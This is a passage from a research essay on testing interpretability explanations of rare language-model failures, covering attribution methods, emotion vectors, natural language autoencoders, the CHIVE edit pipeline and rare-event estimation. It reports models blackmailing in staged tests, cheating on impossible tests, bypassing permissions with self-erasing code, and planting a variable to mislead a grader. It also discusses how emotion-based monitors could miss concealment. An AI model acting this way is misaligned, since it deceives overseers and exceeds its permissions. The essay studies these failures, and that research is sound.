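The researchers sample responses to a prompt until they have one that shows the failure and one that doesn't. For each response they compute a loss, which is higher for less probable responses. They then ask how much the loss would rise if they replaced a feature's value at some token of the prompt with its average over many prompts. If the loss would rise a lot on the response that shows the failure, the feature was making that response more likely.

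Running the model again for each of about two million features would be too expensive, so the method uses a linear approximation:

attribution ≈ −(*g* · *d*) × [(*a* − *ā*) · *d*],

where *a* is the activation at the token, *ā* is the average activation, *d* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the activation. One gradient per response is enough for all the features.

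Suppose a feature has a value of 3 at a token and an average value of 1, and that small increases in it lower the loss on the malicious response at a rate of 0.2 and raise the loss on the harmless one at a rate of 0.1. The attributions are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the malicious response and −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 for the harmless one, a difference of 0.6. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, returning the feature to its average should multiply the odds of the malicious response over the harmless one by e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 0.55.

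A feature at its average value gets an attribution of zero, however strong its effect would be under steering. This brings the method closer to identifying which features the model used to produce the response. The approximation can fail if the gradient changes between the feature's actual value and its average. For example, if the feature's value is so high that its effect has levelled off, the gradient there is close to zero and the method will miss the feature.

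The method estimates how the features active on the prompt shifted the odds between a malicious response and a harmless one. Both responses follow the same prompt, so only the gradients differ, and the method can't explain why one sample was malicious and another harmless.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become generally misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution, using 35 pairs of responses for the first and 148 for the second. Then they steered with each feature and graded the new responses. For both models, these 100 features included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 selected by the older ranking, and their average effect was larger. They also plotted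 the typical effects of steering with random features, a necessary control for this comparison.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It also increased both failures more than any other selected feature, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers labelled it "provocative". GPT-5 described the texts that most activate it as long political argument, and the responses produced by steering with it as aggressive and incendiary.

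The same feature can produce two very different failures, which raises doubt about what the feature explains. One model became generally malicious and the other flattered users' beliefs, and a feature common to both can't account for the difference. Similarly, Freud's wish at most led one to expect a slip of some kind. The case also shows how much the search method matters, because the strongest feature in the misaligned health model was labelled "provocative", quite unlike the toxic characters of the earlier paper.

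For a rare failure, the method takes most of its compute to find the bad responses and little to calculate the attributions. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 35,000 samples to get 35 bad responses.

### The "desperate" vector

Nobody had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail, so its blackmail was harder for Sofroniew and colleagues to explain than the failures of a model deliberately trained on bad answers. But the 22% blackmail rate comes from a staged test of an early version. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The same vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet.

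Sofroniew and colleagues had already checked that emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, they varied only the dose in a user's message about having taken Tylenol (paracetamol). As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. They also tested directly whether a vector's association with the model's preferences matched its effect on them, which few others have done. They measured how strongly each vector's activation correlated with the model's preferences among 64 activities, then steered with 35 of the vectors. The correlation between a vector's association with preference and its effect under steering was 0.85. So association predicted the effect of steering well for preferences, unlike in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

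In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was first active while the model read emails in which other characters sounded desperate. It became active again while the model wrote about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. An alarm based on this vector would therefore have to distinguish the model's own situation from a character's. A reading taken as the model decides on blackmail may also come too late to count as a prediction.

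Other vectors also affected blackmail. Moderate steering with "anger" increased it, while stronger steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail too, and a reader who knew only that result might conclude that the model blackmails because it isn't nervous enough. At least four directions change the blackmail rate, but only "desperate" became well known.

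These experiments show that the vector can control the model's behavior. They also give some evidence that the model uses the vector on its own, since the vector's activation rises at the right moments without any intervention. Stronger evidence would require a removal test like Che and Li's on matched runs with and without blackmail.

### Desperation, or a situation with no way out?

Showing that a feature can control a behaviour also doesn't show what the feature represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left under pressure, and that emotion vectors partly capture these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then work by making the model behave as if it were in such a situation. The Tylenol test can't show whether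 the vectors represent emotions or situations, because a higher dose changes both the situation and the expected emotion.

Peiris draws on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it in April 2026. In tests where the model could take destructive actions, steering it with positive emotions led to more of them. Steering with negative emotions such as paranoia led to fewer, and so did steering with a "perfectionist" vector, which represents a character trait rather than an emotion. But in other tests, desperation, which is also a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated. Peiris argues that situations explain all of these results more simply than emotions do.

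In another episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when the trick seemed likely to fail. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks a change of situation explains this better than an emotion does, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, so this episode is little evidence against the emotion explanation.

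Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with "desperate" sometimes led to cheating in a calm, methodical tone, while reducing "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the output should look desperate, but a cause of what a model does need not affect its tone. The finding does show that a developer can't check for the "desperate" vector by reading the transcript.

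The stronger part of the argument is that a monitor based on emotion vectors could miss concealment. The system card describes two episodes in which the model concealed something: it got around its permissions with code that erased itself, and it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with SAE features and written descriptions of activations, but did not report emotion vectors for them. If the emotion vectors were flat while the features for concealment were strongly active, an emotion-based monitor would miss the behaviour that matters most. Peiris proposes running this comparison, which would take Anthropic little work.

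Another proposed test is whether SAE features for cheating become active before "desperate" does. Peiris says that if they do, or if both rise together, desperation is only a correlate. That doesn't follow, because an earlier feature might represent the situation and cause the model to cheat through the "desperate" direction. To tell whether "desperate" is a correlate or part of the cause, a researcher would have to change the earlier feature while holding "desperate" fixed.

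Both sides accept that the "desperate" direction controls the cheating, but their dispute matters for the remedy. If the direction is only a proxy, teaching a model to stay calm might change its tone without reducing the cheating.

### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, though nobody had tried to make them do so. Researchers investigated this using a technique that doesn't depend on a fixed dictionary of features, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

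A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately. The score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).

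The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation. The descriptions are readable mainly because both models are first trained on ordinary summaries of texts. The later training doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For instance, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that isn't mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more often true than claims about details, and that true claims are more likely to recur at several tokens, so they rely on recurring themes.

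In the transcript with the Russian reply, references to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any. They appeared even before "vodka", an obvious possible trigger in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". In the GPT-2 "keys" audit, by contrast, the failure depended on one word.

The researchers looked at five transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This is a useful control, because it shows that the autoencoder's descriptions didn't just include foreign languages everywhere. But all five transcripts contained the failure. We would also need to know how often such mentions occur when the model goes on to answer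 in English to tell whether they predict a switch.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, on very thin evidence. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. Such examples would teach the model to infer a user's native language from faint signs and answer in it. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

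This is an unusually good check because the malformed examples exist whether or not the descriptions of the activations were accurate. The training data explains why the model switches languages, while the internal representation of Russian helps explain why it switched to Russian and not to Spanish. Suppressing a "Russian" feature would have left the bad data in place, along with the switches to other languages.

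Finding the malformed examples does not show that they caused the failure. To test that, one would retrain the model without them and measure how often it still switched languages.

### What a model "believed" when it misbehaved

Some claims about what a model was thinking during a failure rely on the same technique. In an example from the Mythos Preview system card that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat, the model was told not to use macros (short pieces of code that expand into longer ones). It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to true. The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model wrote nothing about this in its visible output.

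A variable with that name is suspicious even without interpretability, and the descriptions fit it well. But the descriptions come from a system that often makes up details, and they concern a single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could identify false claims about a text by reading it, but they acknowledge that a model's beliefs can't be observed. Their findings about which claims tend to be reliable therefore apply only to claims about the text.

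The researchers tested the general idea on Claude Opus 4.6 in a toy setting. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used a second model to turn both versions into activations. They used the difference between the two as a steering vector. Adding it at that one token made odd answers more common, and was more effective than adding a random vector.

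The edit indicated only that even numbers would be penalised, not that the model should prefer odd ones, so this is good evidence that the model's choice depends on how it represents the reward. But the evidence comes from a different model on a much simpler task. It makes the account of the macro more plausible without showing that a representation of a grader led Mythos Preview to add the variable.

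In another case, someone searching for a deception feature could easily have credited the wrong belief. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave its answer. Descriptions from earlier tokens suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before calling the tool.

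An attribution graph supported this second account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive. The timing of the deception references distinguished the two accounts, and timing also mattered for the hypothetical probe that detects cheating only on the last line of the code.

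A model's beliefs about being tested also affect what a base rate means. When Opus 4.6 took the blackmail test, it didn't blackmail anyone or say that the scenario seemed artificial, but descriptions of its activations included the idea that someone had constructed the scenario to manipulate it. If such descriptions are right, a low rate of blackmail on the test may be weak evidence of a low rate in situations the model takes to be real.

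To check them, the researchers compared tests with real use. They drew 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as test-aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, this rule flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. That is a low false-alarm rate, since any of the 50 tokens in a transcript could have triggered a flag. The rule flagged transcripts from actual tests more often, and rewriting a test to look more realistic made flags less common. So the measure responds to how test-like a situation is, but these comparisons don't address whether the model's awareness of the test kept it from blackmail.

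### The cases compared

The table rates each case on each of the five claims. "Partly" means an experiment supports the claim but doesn't rule out a serious alternative, and "open" means the evidence described above doesn't settle the claim.

| Case | Where the failure occurred | Association | Prediction | Control | Sufficiency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bible verse" neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons of decimals, at least 21% wrong | partly | open | yes | open | partly |
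| "Known answer" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku | A few chosen questions | mixed | open | yes, at high strengths | open | partly |
| "Toxic persona", GPT-4o | Models trained on bad answers | yes, between models | of models, not of runs | yes | open | partly |
| "Provocative" feature, OpenAI models | Models that already misbehaved | open | open | yes | open | estimated by attribution |
| "Desperate" vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Staged tests, 22% blackmail | yes | open | yes | open | partly |
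| Representation of the reply's language, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Training versions, "sometimes" | yes, in five transcripts | open | open | open | open |
| Precomputed answer, Claude Opus 4.6 | A test with a rigged tool | yes, in one transcript | open | open | open | partly |
| Representation of a grader, Claude Mythos Preview | One training transcript | one transcript only | open | open | open | open |

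Control has the most "yes" entries, five out of eight, while sufficiency is open in every case. The Russian replies case came closest to finding a cause, but its row is one of the emptiest because its best evidence came from the training data rather than from an experiment on a feature.

None of the eight cases concerns a failure that anyone has measured and found to be rare in ordinary use. In six of them, researchers provoked the failure, trained it into a model, or could reproduce it easily with the right questions. The other two, the Russian replies and the false claim about macros, arose without anyone trying to cause them and may well have been rare, but both come from training, and neither has a stated rate.

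## How can the claim be tested on failures not yet seen?

In most published cases, researchers explained failures they had already seen. An explanation can easily fit known failures, as the label "cryptographic keys" did in the GPT-2 audit. Predicting what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried is harder, and a correct prediction is much better evidence.

In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed judging explanations in this way and called the standard counterfactual simulatability. A good explanation helps an observer predict how the model's behaviour will change when someone edits a detail of the original prompt. In the causal hierarchy that Joshi and colleagues use, such an edit is an intervention rather than a counterfactual, because researchers measure how a rate changes over many new samples, not what would have happened in one past run.

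A claim about an internal feature yields such predictions only if it includes both which inputs activate the feature and what the feature does. Suppose one team thinks that the "desperate" direction represents desperation, and another thinks that it represents repeated test failures. Both teams would expect less cheating if the task were edited so that the tests could be passed, so that edit wouldn't show which team is right. A better edit would keep the failing tests but add a message that there is no hurry and that an unfinished answer is fine. The first team should then expect much less cheating, while the second should expect about as much as before.

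### An error about a random number

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to thousands of behaviours with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one investigation, a user had asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B about a program with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

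The pipeline then edited the prompt in various ways and sampled new responses.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment added that explains what the two numbers do | 73% |
| The rest of the program removed | 93% |

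Gemma usually makes the mistake only when both names suggest limits. The word "max" rarely causes the error without "min", but a researcher who had tried only the first edit might have blamed "max" alone. The edits established this without anyone reading Gemma's activations, but they don't show how the names lead to the error inside the model.

### How CHIVE produces its test questions

The pipeline takes prompts mostly from a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and keeps this question fixed for the rest of the investigation. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits, with 30 new responses for each, and a separate judge scores how well the results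 support the investigator's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because a language model wrote the explanations and many probably contain errors. Each test question asks whether an edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is "yes" if the rate changed by at least 50 points and "no" if it changed by 15 or less, and they discard edits in between. With 30 responses, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a narrower gap would have produced many wrong labels.

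They also removed questions with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent could not reproduce. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 questions.

### Do interpretability tools improve the predictions?

A predictor, itself a language model, receives the transcript and one proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit matters. The transcript-only baseline has no further information. Other predictors can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

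- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call
- an SAE, which lists the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call

The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a predictor rates an edit that matters above one that doesn't.

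| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues still found no benefit when they varied the number of tool calls and tokens, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool, restored the questions they had removed, or repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

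The tools did influence the predictors. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly became more confident that the edit wouldn't change the recommendation.

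In another case, the descriptions made the prediction worse. Gemma had entered "xqc", the name of a well-known streamer, into a tool that looks up streaming channels, though the user hadn't named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The descriptions instead suggested that Gemma had produced the name as an example of a famous streamer, and they lowered the predictor's probability that changing the setting would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

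On average, the tools mostly repeated what a reader could already find in the transcript. Among 479 edits that mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal relation outright for only three. They contained a weaker clue for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of edits that didn't matter. Adding the clues to the prediction based on the transcript alone raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The same pattern may hold when researchers use these tools to generate explanations. Karvonen and colleagues described to older Claude models how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian. They left out the cause that researchers later found, which was badly translated training examples. Opus 4.1 included this cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. However, the people who wrote the description knew the cause and may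 have hinted at it unintentionally.

Asking the model about its own behaviour may not add much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own responses, and it became about as accurate at this as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so they found no evidence that Qwen used special access to its own workings.

### What the result means for rare and serious failures

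CHIVE excluded rare failures by design. It included only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses, and it counted an edit as mattering only if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points. Eliminating the cause of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would lower its rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

The tools might do better on failures that are rare across samples, because a text-only predictor would have less evidence to use. But nobody has shown that they do, and CHIVE gives no reason to assume it.

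The researchers also limited the tools to reading activations. They excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. The results therefore aren't evidence against installation and removal tests.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why the finding might not apply to Anthropic's system cards, which report investigations of misbehaviour using similar tools. Most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake, while system cards cover behaviours like writing code to fool a grader, which models may represent more distinctly. System cards also tend to include claims about what a model believed, and may focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific.

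But such claims often imply a counterfactual. If a system card reports that the model considered a way round its permissions legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have taken that route had it thought it illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore think that causal claims from these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They add that most system-card case studies don't include a transcript-only comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Their caution seems right, because the tools gave no measurable help on questions whose answers researchers could check.

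### How many runs a test needs

CHIVE could manage with 30 responses per edit because its behaviours were common. To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about

runs per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

| Change in the failure rate | Runs per group | Expected failures before and after |
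|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | about 471,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 2% to 0.1% | about 450 | 9 and 0.5 |
| 0.1% to zero | about 7,800 | 8 and 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the failure rate halves, and the test requires about 70 failures in total. The number of runs needed to collect them depends on the base rate. Large effects need far fewer runs, so a feature that causes nearly all of the failures is much easier to confirm than one that causes half of them.

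A test with no failures is also easy to misread, because zero failures in n runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.

Suppose a developer suppresses a feature that supposedly causes a 1 in 1,000 failure and then sees 1,000 clean runs. The failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Even if the suppression did nothing, 1,000 clean runs would occur 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, and these have to come from the range of prompts that the claim covers, because repeated samples of one prompt don't measure the failure rate on others.

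### Replaying a run from just before it fails

One way to get more failures is to reuse the runs that failed. The researcher cuts a failing transcript at some token, restores any files and tools to their state at that moment, and lets the model continue many times with new random draws. Doing this at several points shows when the failure became likely. In a hypothetical case, a model cheats at these rates:

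| Where the continuations start | Share that cheat |
|---|---|
| At the beginning of the response | 0.1% |
| After the third failed test | 0.5% |
| After the model writes that there may be a way round the tests | 40% |
| After it opens the test file to edit it | 98% |

A feature that becomes active only after the last of these points can't explain why the model cheated, because the model was already almost certain to cheat by then. A feature that rises just before the model writes about a way around the tests is a much better candidate. Researchers can test it with about 80 continuations per group from that point, instead of 47,000 full runs, if lowering the feature halves the cheating rate from 40% to 20%.

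However, the experiment covers only what happens after the cut. If the feature contributes by making the model write that sentence, lowering the feature afterwards may have no effect, even though it was a cause. The activations for earlier tokens also still reflect its earlier influence unless the researcher changes them too. Starting earlier partly avoids these problems but requires more continuations, because the failure rate is lower there.

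Continuations of one transcript also share everything before the cut, so 80 of them are less informative than 80 separate failures. To find out how far the result generalises, the researcher needs to replay several failing runs and estimate how often ordinary runs reach a similar point. If 1 run in 500 contains such a sentence and the model cheats in 40% of those runs, they produce 8 failures in every 10,000 runs. If the overall rate is 10 failures in 10,000, runs with such a sentence account for 80% of them, and the other 20% happen in some other way.

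Statisticians use a related method, multilevel splitting, to estimate very small probabilities. They start with many random samples, keep those that come closest to the rare event, make varied copies of them, and repeat. If a tenth of the samples pass each of three stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the activations of models with one to four layers. The method needs a measure of how close a sample is to the event. Their event was the model outputting a particular token, so they could compare the model's score for that token with its scores for the other tokens. A researcher studying cheating would first have to find a comparable measure of how close a sample is to cheating.

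### Searching for inputs on which the failure is common

Researchers can also look for prompts that often produce the failure, like those in the staged blackmail test. This assumes that the failure has the same causes on those prompts as in ordinary use.

If researchers know how their prompts differ from ordinary ones, they can correct the failure rate by importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to

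weight = (probability of the prompt in ordinary use) ÷ (probability of the prompt in the search).

Suppose 1% of ordinary programming tasks have impossible tests, but researchers build a set of 1,000 tasks in which half do. Each task with impossible tests then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the model cheats on 25 of those 500 tasks and on none of the other 500, its estimated rate of cheating in ordinary use is 25 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 2,000.

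The estimate will be too low if the search misses some inputs that cause failures. A developer also rarely knows how likely a given prompt is in real use, though a rough figure for a whole category of tasks may be enough.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods against known probabilities. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and several kinds of artificial text. For each combination of model and text, they used over four billion runs to measure how often the model outputs each token, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, with prompts chosen by following the model's gradients, gave the best estimates.

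Still, a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so it is easy to work out how often each should occur.

### Estimating a rate without seeing the failure

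Wu and Hilton's alternative needs no examples of the failure. They split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs gave over four billion artificial activations, some of which produce the rare token. This works if the two parts vary independently. On most of their tests, the method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu point out that the parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Overestimation may be acceptable to a developer who is mainly worried about underestimating a danger.

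All of these experiments concern a single output token. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic failures, such as Claude models giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimated the probability that each prompt produces the failure, even when that probability is tiny, which helps show whether a failure is rare across prompts or across samples.

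They then forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. If *p* is a prompt's probability of failure, they calculate

score = −log(−log *p*)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The line then gives about 1 in 180 for the riskiest in 10,000 prompts and 1 in 49 for the riskiest in 100,000.

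The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast risk among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and that the pattern among the ten riskiest test prompts continues. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* reports that the forecasts are usually too high, but can be too low if the test set contains no prompts of a rare type that often fails. An unexpected failure may well come from such a prompt.

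A third method uses a second model in which the failure is common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri paired Qwen 3 4B with a copy that complies with harmful requests much more often because its refusal direction has been removed. They mixed the two models' scores for each possible next token. Over most of the range, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share rose. If compliance is 10% when the original model's share is one half and 1% when it is three quarters, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1% for the original model alone.

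Among prompts the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, the method predicted which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to be as accurate. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. It might fail to hold, for example, if the original model sometimes fails for a reason unrelated to refusal.

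These estimates are useful for calculating a detector's precision but are usually too rough to show that a feature contributes to a failure. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, a researcher can't tell whether ablating the feature has halved the failure rate.

### A protocol for ten observed failures

Suppose a model has failed ten times in 10,000 runs, and a researcher has searched for a feature and found one that was active in eight of the ten failures. The researcher used those failures to choose the feature, so can't also use them to test it. The researcher could test it on new failures as follows.

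1. Write down the claim before collecting new data. It should identify the feature, the tokens at which to read it, the threshold for calling it active, the kind of prompts it covers and the question that decides whether a run failed. It should also predict the feature's recall and false-alarm rate, and list several edits to the prompt that should change the failure rate and several that should not. If the claim fails and the researcher chooses another feature, the test has to start again with new failures.

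2. Test the prediction on new failures. Another 10,000 runs should give about ten, which is enough to rule out a lucky match now that there is only one feature to test. But ten failures give a very rough estimate of recall. If the feature is active in eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. With 40 out of 50, it runs from 66% to 90%. The thousands of successful runs give a precise false-alarm rate at no extra cost.

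3. Compare the feature with the transcript and the raw activations. One comparison is a simple rule based on words in the prompt, which did as well as the top feature in the GPT-2 audit. Another is a language model that reads the transcript, and a third is a probe on the full activations. Each should have access only to the text or activations up to the token at which the researcher reads the feature. Ten failures are too few to train a good probe, so it may need examples from prompts that provoke the failure. The researcher can also ask one predictor to forecast the effects of the edits from the transcript alone, and another to do so from the transcript and the explanation. If the second does no better, the explanation hasn't helped to predict the model's behaviour. These comparisons can be cheap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran all their experiments on a laptop, and recording the activations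 for 300 prompts took about ten minutes.

4. Run removal and installation tests within the feature's natural range. Replaying the failing transcripts from a point where the model fails fairly often makes this affordable, provided the feature is already active there and the researcher uses several transcripts. Random features that change the activations by a similar amount serve as a control, and the model should still be able to do the task honestly.

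5. Report how many failures the feature leaves unexplained. Suppose it was inactive in 10 of 50 new failures, and removing it prevents half of the other 40. It then accounts for about 20 of the 50, and 60% remain unexplained. The uncertainty belongs in the report too. Even if the feature was active in all ten of ten new failures, as many as 26% of all failures could still occur without it, because a sample of ten would miss them 5% of the time.
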